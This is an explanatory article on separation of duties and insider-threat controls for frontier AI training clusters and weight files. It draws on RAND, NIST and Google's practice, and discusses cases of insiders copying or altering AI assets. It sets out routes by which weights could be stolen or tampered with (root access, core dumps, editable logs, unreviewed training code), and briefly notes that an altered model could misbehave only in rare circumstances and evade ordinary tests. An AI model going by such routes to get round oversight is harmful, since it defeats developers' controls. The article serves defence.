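# Separation of duties and insider threat controls for frontier AI training infrastructure and model weights

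## What is separation of duties, and who is an insider at an AI developer?

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task among several people so that no one person can both carry it out and conceal it. Businesses use it to protect payments, and armed forces use it to control nuclear weapons. Developers of the most capable AI models have adopted it for the computers they use to train their models and the files that store them. Without it, one employee with enough permissions could copy or alter a model without anyone else knowing.

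An insider is someone with authorized access to the developer's people, buildings or systems. This includes employees as well as contractors, such as the contractor who repairs the cooling in the data centre.

### The life of a weight file

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of code that runs them. During training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, so that the model's predictions gradually improve. RAND (2024), a study of weight theft by the American policy research organisation, put the leading models at the time at terabytes in size and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. To run the model, they need only computers and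 knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. They may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. One model can pass through all five.

During training, the weights sit in the memory of the training cluster, which consists of thousands of linked processors. The training program periodically saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. A long run therefore leaves many near-copies of the model in storage before the model is finished. Researchers start and stop jobs for the runs they designed and often read the checkpoints. Cluster administrators keep the machines and scheduling software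 working, which can require control over every job and disk. Identity administrators run the system that decides what each account may do. They may never open a weight file, but they can give anyone, including themselves, permission to open it. Security staff read the logs and run monitoring tools that have extensive access to the same machines.

Staff then do research on the finished model, fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower material) and testing what it can do. RAND noted that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives its user full access to the weights. Other employees start using the model for their own work, and outside testers may examine it before release. Many testers only send questions and read the answers, so they have no weights to steal, but some arrangements give testers more access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry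 body whose members are AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* clearly scoped rules of use for any third party that handles model assets during testing.

Most customers then reach the model through a text interface, while the weights stay on a server that often belongs to another company. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) observed that American cloud providers supply the infrastructure for many of the leading developers, so the cloud companies' engineers and data-centre technicians also count as insiders. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, that customer's administrators do too. So do people with no technical role. RAND recounts, for example, how attackers posing as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank fitted devices that recorded keystrokes.

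The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many of these people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size was unnecessary or unworkable.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights. The thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions and can make further copies. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The copy need not be exact, since a version that stores each weight in only four bits still performs decently. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that security engineers still draw on, Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a theft might sometimes replace prevention. In their example, an army that knows the enemy has its tactical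 plan can draw up another, which makes the stolen plan worthless. Weights do not lose their value in this way, because training a better model does not make the stolen one less capable.

### One payment and one copy

Suppose an accounts office owes a supplier £40,000. One clerk enters the payment, and the software holds it until a second clerk, who has looked at the invoice, approves it. This is two-party authorization, which requires a second authorized person to agree before a sensitive action runs. At the end of the month, a third employee compares the bank statement with the ledger, so the clerk who enters payments cannot also hide a false one. Dividing entry, approval and checking among different people is called separation of duties. Neither clerk can open the payroll or change the supplier's bank details, because their work does not require it. This restriction is an example of least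 privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access that the task needs.

People use these names loosely, but an office can have one of these protections without another. For example, it might require two signatures but still let the first clerk keep the books.

The same arrangement works for a weight file. An engineer has to move a finished model from the training cluster to the servers that will run it for customers. She files a request that names the file, the destination and the reason, and a colleague who knows about the launch approves it. An automated service makes the copy, so the engineer never holds the file. Her permission to start the transfer expires that evening. The service records the transfer in a log that neither she nor her colleague can edit, and someone on the security team reads the entry.

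Anthropic described a similar design in 2023. Nobody would have persistent access to the most important environments. Staff would instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The company wanted to apply this rule to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy leading models. It said it was still putting the controls in place, so the post describes its plans and doesn't show how well the controls worked. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a general version called quorum-based access, in which two or more administrators must cooperate on a critical task. A quorum is the number of authorized people who must agree before the action runs, such as three out of seven.

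A false payment creates a discrepancy in the accounts, which the month-end check will probably find, and the bank may recover some of the money. Copying model weights creates no such discrepancy because the original file is still there. A log reviewer can deter a thief or catch a slow theft partway through, but once the log shows a completed copy, the loss is permanent. Prior approval therefore matters much more for copying weights than for making payments.

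### Two papers behind the principle

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, including least privilege and what they called separation of privilege. Separation of privilege means that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, an observation they credited to R. Needham in 1973. The designer can give the two keys to different people, organisations or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. Saltzer and Schroeder gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples.

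They also saw how such a scheme can fail. Suppose someone asks whether a user named O'Hara can access a certain file. Checking the list of permitted users is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the list, or change who can edit it, and so on up. At an AI developer, that chain leads to the identity administrators, who can look harmless on a chart of who reads the weights. A rule that two people must approve each copy gives little protection if one administrator can appoint the second person.

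The other founding paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), drew on commercial practice. Clark and Wilson objected that most discussions of computer security, like the US Department of Defense's criteria, focused on keeping secrets, whereas a business cares first about whether its records are correct. Their policy had two main rules: staff may change important data only through approved programs, and duties must be separate. In the most basic form of separation, the person who certifies such a program may not also run it. For weights, this means that the engineer who writes and signs off the export tool should not use it on the real model.

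An AI developer has to protect both secrecy and integrity. Theft of the weights is a failure of secrecy, the military concern. An insider who tampers with the weights, or with the code that trains them, damages the model's integrity, which was Clark and Wilson's concern. RAND's study covers only theft, so a developer could follow it closely and still need more protection against tampering.

Specialists soon met to discuss the paper, in October 1987, and the meeting led to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Nash and Poland later examined a security product widely used for commercial financial transactions. They found that it enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duty, although it satisfied neither the Defense Department's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described a "dynamic" form of separation, in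 which the right to take the next step depends on who took the last one. Two clerks can swap roles from one payment to the next as long as neither approves a payment they entered. Engineers who approve one another's requests for access work similarly. Passing or failing a formal rule therefore seems a poor guide to whether an arrangement is sound, and it is better to ask whether any one person could carry out a prohibited act and hide it.

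### Kinds of insider, and what a second person can stop

The word "insider" has two meanings in the security literature. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses it only for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The British government's authority on personnel security used a similar definition until 2023, when it widened the term to anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The wider meaning is the practical one for dividing duties, because a developer has to decide what each account may do before knowing who will abuse it.

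Martin and Mercer list the advantages insiders have over outsiders: their colleagues' trust, legitimate access, knowledge of the organisation and its security and, in some cases, authority over others. That authority can weaken two-party authorization, because an approver who reports to the requester may not feel free to refuse.

A malicious insider intends to take or damage something. The motive may be money, a grievance or a cause, and RAND adds that capable states train people and place them in sensitive jobs. Recruiters can also lie about who they are, for example by posing as someone trying to slow AI down when they approach an employee who thinks it is moving too fast. Separation of duties works best against a malicious insider acting alone. It fails if the second person is part of the plan, or if one person's job already gives them everything they need, as when a researcher can read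 the checkpoints without filing a request.

A careless insider means no harm, but RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people like this. For example, an employee might send a checkpoint to the wrong storage area or leave a password in shared code. An approver might well catch the first mistake, because the transfer has to be requested, but the second involves no request to review. The Frontier Model Forum expects quorum rules to reduce negligent errors as well as malice. That is plausible for errors like the misdirected checkpoint, though its brief gives no measurements.

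Coercion can start with a threat against an employee or the employee's family. RAND describes how an adversary may also talk an employee into a minor breach, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose it unless the employee does more. If duties are separated, the adversary has to coerce two people at once, and the victim can truthfully say that they cannot do it alone. However, a coerced request looks the same to the approver as a willing one, so the approver has to notice that the request makes no sense.

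An outsider using a stolen staff account is not an insider, but software cannot distinguish the two. Attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to enter the US Office of Personnel Management's systems, in a breach that affected tens of millions of background-check records. A rule of two still prevents a thief with one account from acting alone, but a thief who controls two accounts can make a request with one and approve it with the other. Even with one account, the thief may get approval from someone who trusts the colleague named on the request.

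These types overlap in practice. Martin and Mercer think the most harmful insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service. RAND also lists a case in which executives themselves agree to let an outside party in, often covertly. Dividing duties among employees does little to prevent this, because executives can instruct both the person who requests an action and the person who approves it.

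RAND ranks protection for model weights on five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The levels cover insider threats only from SL3 up, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

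## What have insiders at AI developers done, and what could one administrator do?

The insider cases that have reached American courts concern design documents, company files and recorded conversations. Two models have leaked in full, both after their developers had given copies to people outside the company. None of these cases involves an administrator copying a model from the developer's own storage, so working out what one administrator could do also requires looking at the permissions the job carries.

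### Files that left Google and xAI

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for graphics processors in its supercomputing centres. According to Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies*, the job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the centres' hardware, software and AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded files to a personal cloud account, more than 1,000 of them according to the indictment described in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The files covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one training cluster. A rival could use them to build a better cluster but would still have to train its own model.

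Google did not catch the uploads as they happened. According to the original 2024 indictment, Google searched Ding's network history at the end of December 2023, after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. By then, he had also downloaded the material to his own computer. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge at Google so that the building's entry records would falsely show him in the office.

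A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, but the theft convictions stood. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit during the months he was copying files. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* compares this with a standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sentence came more than four years after the first upload, so developers shouldn't count on the courts to deter other insiders.

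Elon Musk's company xAI brought a civil case against Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its chatbot Grok. The central claims are still allegations. According to CCN's *Elon Musk*, xAI alleged that Li copied trade secrets from his company laptop to personal storage on the day he received millions of dollars in stock, then resigned three days later. He had taken a job at OpenAI, but in September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there until xAI could confirm that he no longer had the material.

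xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Lin dismissed that suit in June 2026 without leave to try again, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reported. She said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's liability, so it doesn't settle whether Li copied the files.

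Both men's jobs gave them access to confidential material, so neither needed to break in. The material was also small. Prosecutors at Ding's trial relied on about 2,000 pages of documents, while a leading model's weights run to terabytes. RAND notes that this size makes weights easier to monitor, whereas an engineer can leave with a model's architecture memorized. A cap on outgoing data that would stop a copy of the weights might not have stopped Ding's uploads. His success is therefore weak evidence that someone could have taken a model the same way.

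### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He was not authorized to enter the executive conference room where staff found a hidden audio recorder on 30 September 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had plugged it into the back of a television, and OpenAI concluded it had been there since about 28 September.

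The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it nearly a dozen times that month, according to the criminal complaint, as reported in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI said filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The company said it had used its own models to examine the device and identify who planted it. It also said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

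In a later filing, on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, some of which may contain trade secrets (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). If the prosecutors are right, the recording had gone on for weeks before anyone noticed, even though the device behind the television had been there only about two days.

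They also allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported their claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had urged him to come home and join an AI initiative, and that he had booked a one-way flight to Riyadh for three days after his arrest. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

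Alfozan is charged with unlawful interception of conversations, a less serious offense than espionage. Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. The court later released him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the court to reverse that decision, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

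Dividing control over the weights would limit what an eavesdropper could do with what he heard in that room, though it would not have kept a recorder out. Knowing when a launch will happen or who approves it does not by itself give him access to the stored weights.

### Two leaked models and one altered prompt

RAND's count of one or arguably two irreversible leaks is based on press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone posted a link to the files on the public forum 4chan. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

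In both cases, the developer had handed over complete copies, so its approval rules no longer governed what happened to them. Both leaks became public because someone published the files. A person who took a model for private use, or for a government, would have no reason to announce it.

An employee can also do damage without taking anything. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish its system prompts and add checks so that no employee could change them without review.

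Users noticed the change within hours because Grok's replies were so odd. A subtler change might have lasted much longer, especially one made to the training data or the weights. xAI already required review, but one person was apparently able to make the change without it. Such a rule only protects a system if the software blocks unreviewed changes.

### Outsiders with the reach of staff

In 2026, two security companies showed how far an outsider could get into a developer's internal systems. The Argentine news site Infobae describes both cases, drawing on a Washington Post report for the second. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI services, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

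Later in the year, the startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. It used AI agents to find flaws in sales and personnel software from outside suppliers. From there it reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said nobody had reached customers' conversations, its code or its model weights. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum.

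Each company has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells AI security services and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better. He also said that connecting outside suppliers' software is a huge problem for any company. His assessment deserves more weight than either company's, but he was judging the intrusion, not the protection around the weights.

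Infobae's account of the two intrusions and the OpenAI recorder does not suggest that anyone involved tried to reach the model weights. It therefore doesn't support Infobae's conclusion that developers' strong protections around their models stopped all three. The intrusions do show that the business side of a developer can be much easier to enter. Its personnel and IT systems hold information about who does which job, which an intruder could use to choose a target or pose convincingly as a colleague.

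### RAND's categories of attack

These cases fit into a longer list. RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might get at weights and grouped them into nine categories.

| RAND's category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Flaws in software, with or without an available fix |
| Compromising existing credentials | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords, widening an account's permissions |
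| Undermining the access control system | Flaws or hidden backdoors in the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Faulty settings, less secure copies, less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software, imitation of a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, leaked physical signals, entry to isolated networks |
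| Unauthorized physical access | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | Outside services, borrowed code, vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, placing a job candidate, pressure on the organisation, access the organisation approves |

Only the last category is about recruiting or pressuring people, but RAND's experts said insider threats span many of the others too. For example, placing a recorder behind a television combines physical access with eavesdropping. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed much more about how feasible particular human, physical and supply-chain attacks are, and most of all about what the most capable states can do.

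Administrators don't fit easily into this list, because their job already includes much of what an attacker has to achieve. An outsider with a stolen password must find a way to expand the account's permissions, whereas an identity administrator can grant them. A storage administrator may know about a forgotten backup with weaker protection than the original, because they made it.

### Four harms

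A person who controls a training cluster or weight storage could copy a model, alter it, delete it or run it without authorization. Controls that prevent one of these actions may do little to prevent the others.

Any administrator who can read a stored model can in principle copy it. Ding's case suggests that a developer relying on logs may discover copying late, since Google's records revealed his uploads only when someone searched them months later. An administrator who also controls the logs might delete that evidence.

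Altering covers changes to the weights, the training data or the code around them. It may not require a large transfer, so a limit on outgoing data won't catch it. The developer can go back to an earlier version if it knows when the change happened and has a copy it can trust. Noticing the change is the difficult part. The change to Grok's prompt was obvious, but a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could pass ordinary tests.

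Deletion is easier to notice. Losing one checkpoint might set training back a few hours, but losing every copy of a finished model could mean repeating the whole run. None of the cases above involved deletion, but an angry administrator who controls both the main storage and the backups could delete every copy. Backups protect against this if someone else controls them. Each backup is also another copy to guard, and RAND lists less secure copies among the ways attackers get round a security system. A developer therefore has to give up some protection against theft to protect against loss.

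Unauthorized running means using the model or the cluster for a purpose that the developer has not approved. An employee might run a version without the usual safeguards, perhaps to help an outside group with work that the public version would refuse, or might use expensive processors for a private project. Controls on copying would miss this because the weights never leave the developer's systems. The scheduling software would record the job, but a cluster administrator may be able to label it as routine maintenance.

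One administrator could do all four if their account controls storage, permissions, backups and logs. The cases don't show how common such accounts are at AI developers.

### Fifty trusted people

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, offered a calculation about copying in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, published. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the model is

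0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 64%. Nevo thinks even this estimate is optimistic, because he doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees who can be trusted that much when the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The calculation shows how small individual risks add up, but its result depends heavily on the illustrative 2% risk per person. With a risk of 0.1%, the chance of a leak among 50 people falls to about 5%. The calculation also assumes that people act independently, which is doubtful because a shared grievance or a single recruiter could lead several people to leak at once.

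It also shows what a second person might contribute. If a copy needs two willing participants, the relevant figure is the chance that at least two members of the group would take part. Keeping Nevo's 2% gives these results:

| People with access | One person is enough | Two must take part |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

A two-person rule for 50 people still leaves a higher risk than no rule for ten. Limiting the group to ten and applying the rule reduces the risk far more than either measure alone. The right-hand column overstates the risk because two willing thieves still have to find each other, but it also understates it because one thief could deceive an honest approver and need no accomplice. The left-hand column still applies to an administrator who can appoint the approver or switch off the rule.

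### Thefts that nobody has found

The known cases are a poor sample of what has happened, because a careful insider who copied weights and kept quiet would not appear among them. Google looked through Ding's history after he had promoted his company in public. OpenAI's staff found a physical object. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks were discovered because someone posted the files.

Similarly, many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers believed to work for Russian intelligence corrupted updates to widely used software. They had about 14 months of undetected access to organisations including Microsoft and the Pentagon. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore be too low, and RAND thinks this is especially true of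 the most advanced methods.

OpenAI's statement that it has no indications of weight theft by Alfozan is only as reliable as the logs it checked, and the same is true of Anthropic's statement about Cathedral. If a developer's administrators can edit its logs, it cannot tell whether no theft occurred or a theft was well hidden. Both statements may well be correct. Terabytes are hard to move unnoticed, which is a reason to expect fewer thefts of weights than of documents.

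## How are duties divided in a training cluster?

A developer divides control of storage, permissions, backups and logs among several people so that no one administrator has it all, then checks that nobody can gain control of them all. Checking is harder than dividing the work, because control over one layer of a cluster often brings control over the next.

### What the standard asks for

The usual starting point is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a 2020 catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal agencies. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and then to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties", so that the permissions in the software match the division on paper.

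NIST lets each organisation decide which duties to separate, but it gives some examples. Different people should handle an organisation's main functions and its support functions, and the support functions should also be split among different people. Staff who administer access control should not also administer audit. The last example matters most for model weights, because an identity administrator who grants herself access to a checkpoint should not be able to delete the log entry that records it.

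NIST also warns that a conflict can span several systems, so a developer has to check roles in the storage software against roles in the backup software. Like the two-clerk rule for payments, the control targets malicious activity by one person acting "without collusion".

Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, adapted the catalogue to supercomputers, including those that train AI models. Their draft covered nearly 300 controls and added guidance on 60 of them, but not on AC-5. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) also tailors 60 controls.

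The Frontier Model Forum's definition of separation of duties goes further than NIST's by requiring that no individual person *or team* can carry out operations with a broad impact on the whole system. Two administrators who share a manager could not meet this requirement by approving each other's requests, as they could if the rule covered only individuals. The brief does not list which duties conflict, and the Forum presents it as a starting point that may not suit every firm.

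### Roles, and two ways to keep them apart

Most organisations implement such rules with role-based access control. The developer defines roles, such as storage administrator or researcher, attaches permissions to each role and assigns people to roles. When someone changes jobs, the developer removes their old role instead of revoking hundreds of separate permissions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists this method among the ways to restrict access to source code and weights.

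Guo and colleagues apply separation of duties to a cluster divided into four zones, a layout from *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). Everyone with an account can log in to the access zone. Only administrators can enter the management zone. In the computing zone, where jobs run, users can reach only the machines that the scheduler has assigned to them. Only administrators can log in to the storage zone, and users get their files through an interface. Permissions in one zone need not carry over to another.

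This layout separates users from administrators, but it does much less to separate administrators from one another. Guo and colleagues leave the number of administrator roles to local policy. The storage interface also gives limited protection against copying. Their example of this interface is a mounted file system, which makes remote files appear as an ordinary folder. A researcher who can open a checkpoint that way can copy it without logging in to the storage server.

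A developer can keep two roles apart in two ways. Under static separation, nobody may ever hold both. Under dynamic separation, someone may hold both but may not use both in the same task, like the clerks who could swap roles from one payment to the next.

Let R(u) be the set of roles that person u holds, and A(u, t) the roles that u uses in task t. For two conflicting roles r and s, the rules are:

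- static: {r, s} ⊄ R(u) for every person u
- dynamic: {r, s} ⊄ A(u, t) for every person u and task t

Nobody can use a role they do not hold, so any arrangement that satisfies the static rule also satisfies the dynamic one. The static rule is stricter and needs more staff.

The dynamic rule works only if the software can identify two actions as part of the same task. Code review meets this condition because the author and the reviewer act on the same numbered change. Erasing evidence usually doesn't meet it. For example, an administrator might copy a file in March and edit the log in May, and nothing would link the two actions. Roles that could hide each other's misuse therefore need static separation.

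### The conflicts, layer by layer

The table applies these rules to a training cluster. The pairings follow from AC-5 and from what each role can access, and a developer would have to adapt them to its own systems.

| Layer | Who runs it | What that role can do alone | Must not be combined with | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Data-centre technicians, guards | Remove a drive, attach a device, cut the power | Custody of the keys that unlock the drives | Static |
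| Host machines | System administrators | Read a machine's memory, change its software | Control of the list of approved machine software | Static |
| Scheduler | Cluster operators | Start, stop or relabel jobs | Ownership of the rules on which programs may run | Static |
| Identity system | Identity administrators | Give any account any permission | Administration of logs | Static |
| Training code | Researchers, engineers | Add code that copies or alters the model | Approval of the same change | Dynamic |
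| Build system | Build administrators | Sign a program that nobody has reviewed | Writing training code | Static |
| Datasets and checkpoints | Storage administrators | Copy, replace or delete stored files | Control of the backups | Static |
| Logs | Security monitoring staff | Erase or change the record of an action | Any role whose actions the logs record | Static |

General guidance for supercomputers needs some adjustment for training clusters, because a checkpoint from late in a training run, though an intermediate result, is nearly as valuable as the finished model. Guo and colleagues note that backing up everything may be too expensive and that intermediate results often have little value in themselves, which may be true of a weather simulation.

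Their advice on logs raises a similar problem. They suggest logging the management zone in the most detail, then the access zone, with storage and computing last, because thousands of machines working in parallel can record the same event many times. This order suits a developer worried about administrators abusing their powers, but a researcher who reads a checkpoint through the normal file interface may leave a trace mainly in the storage zone. A developer guarding weights therefore has good reason to log access to checkpoints in full, even if it records less about other files.

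The people who run the internal network belong beside the system administrators in the table, because traffic between a cluster's machines can include pieces of the model during training. Guo and colleagues say that encrypting this traffic may not be practical yet and suggest private networks instead.

Even a well-divided cluster may give too many people access. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) observe that collecting data and training a model takes so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights. Their first line of defence is least privilege, which gives people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. A dedicated team continuously supervises who can reach which part of the infrastructure and how each person uses that access. The team looks for permissions it can withdraw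 and for signs that an outsider is manipulating someone. It would fit in the bottom row of the table because it needs to see everyone's permissions but should not be able to grant any.

Shah and colleagues also want fewer people to be able to reach the weights on their own. They propose building interfaces through which researchers can do their normal work, and then hardening those interfaces. They call their approach exploratory and do not say how many people at Google DeepMind can read the weights.

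### Reviewed code and signed builds

Training code has to read and write the model weights, so a researcher who can change that code may be able to read or alter the weights without permission to open the files herself. The AI developer therefore needs a second person to review each code change, and proof that the cluster is running the code that person reviewed.

Google has published an unusually detailed account of how it does this for its own services. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* takes its name from Borg, the system that schedules jobs on the company's machines. Google (2019) announced the first version of the account in December 2019, and Lees and Chuvakin (2025) were still presenting the method as Google's practice in November 2025. A change passes through four stages:

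1. An engineer proposes a change to the code. At least one other engineer must approve it, and so must the owners of the system it affects.
2. A locked-down build system, separate from the employees who use it, turns the code into a program. It attaches a signed certificate that records the source code, the build settings and a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the finished file. If anyone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.
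3. Someone asks Borg to run the program. Each service has a written policy on what may run under its identity, and Borg checks the program against that policy. If the program passes, Borg issues the credentials that the job needs to prove its identity to other services. If it fails, the job does not start, even if the person asking is otherwise authorized to run jobs.
4. A separate process checks at least once a day that running jobs still comply, and it alerts the service's owners if one does not.

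An engineer might build a modified program on his own laptop and try to run it as an official job. The program would have no valid certificate, so it would get no credentials and could not reach the data, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

Google also reviews the settings that an engineer passes to a program in the same way as the code, since someone could do harm by changing where an otherwise harmless program sends its output. The policy is itself code, so an engineer cannot relax it without a reviewer's approval. Google keeps the source code for at least 18 months, which lets investigators see what a job ran.

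Google acknowledges several gaps in this method. Staff can override the check in an emergency, and some services have approved exceptions that weaken it or turn it off. Google often cannot review every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses. The most important gap for AI is in research. Google says the iterative development of machine-learning code does not suit human review before each deployment, so it uses "alternative controls" there, which it does not describe.

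Anthropic was more optimistic in 2023, when it wrote that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic was describing the release of a finished model and Google was describing the experiments that come before it. Releases are rare and can wait for review, while a researcher trying out ideas may change her code many times a day.

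One compromise is to base the controls on what each job can access. Google lets jobs run with fewer controls if they have no access to sensitive data. An AI developer could likewise let researchers run unreviewed code on small models and require review for any job that loads its best model. However, some research only makes sense on the best model.

Developers outside Google do not get these checks automatically. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, explains that Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, will run a program without verifying who built, signed or reviewed it. Block had to write an addition that checks a program's signatures before it can enter Block's clusters.

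### One training run

A single training run shows how the divisions work together. A researcher starts the run, a machine fails overnight, an administrator repairs it, and the job writes a checkpoint. Without controls, one person could reach the weights at each point described below.

1. **The researcher submits the job.** Her code handles the weights, so a few extra lines could send a copy somewhere else. A second engineer reviews the code and its settings, the build system signs the program, and the job runs under an identity that can write only to the storage set aside for this run.
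2. **A cluster operator schedules it.** He could start a second job under the same identity and have it read the checkpoints. The scheduler refuses any program that the policy does not allow, and a different team owns the policy.
3. **A machine fails.** When a program crashes, the operating system may save the contents of its memory to help engineers find the fault. On a training machine, this file, called a core dump, could contain part of the model, and anyone who debugs the crash could read it. Google disables core dumps in its production services to protect secrets such as root access keys, and accepts that debugging becomes harder. An AI developer could do the same on machines that hold weights.
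4. **An administrator repairs the machine.** With full control of it, he could read whatever remains in memory or on the local disk. The scheduler should therefore move the job elsewhere, cancel the machine's credentials and clear it before he starts. If he has to work on a live machine, he can send his commands through an intermediary program. Google uses one called the Tool Proxy, so that engineers cannot run arbitrary commands directly on servers. In a sample policy that Google published, an administrator's command runs only after a lead approves it.
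5. **The machine returns to service.** The administrator could have left altered software on it, ready for the next job. An automatic check compares the machine's software with an approved version before the scheduler uses it again. Google removes or repairs machines that fail such a check. The person who made the repair must not control the list of approved versions.
6. **The job writes a checkpoint.** A storage administrator could copy the file, and so could the researcher if she can open it. Encryption stops the storage administrator, provided someone else controls the keys. The researcher can use a testing service that loads the checkpoint and returns only the results.

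At every point, the system also sends a record to logs that none of these people can edit.

The divisions around the repair are the most convincing, because an administrator can fix a broken machine without seeing the model. A large model is usually spread over many machines, so any one of them may hold only a fragment. Code review is weaker, because the reviewer has to recognise a malicious change in experimental code that may look odd even when nobody has tampered with it. The testing service helps researchers who need scores, but those who study a model's internal workings may need the weights themselves.

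### Root access and shared accounts

On most clusters, an account called root can read any file on a machine and change any program. If a developer puts three different people in charge of the scheduler, the storage software and the logs, but one administrator has root access to the machines that run all three, that administrator effectively holds every role.

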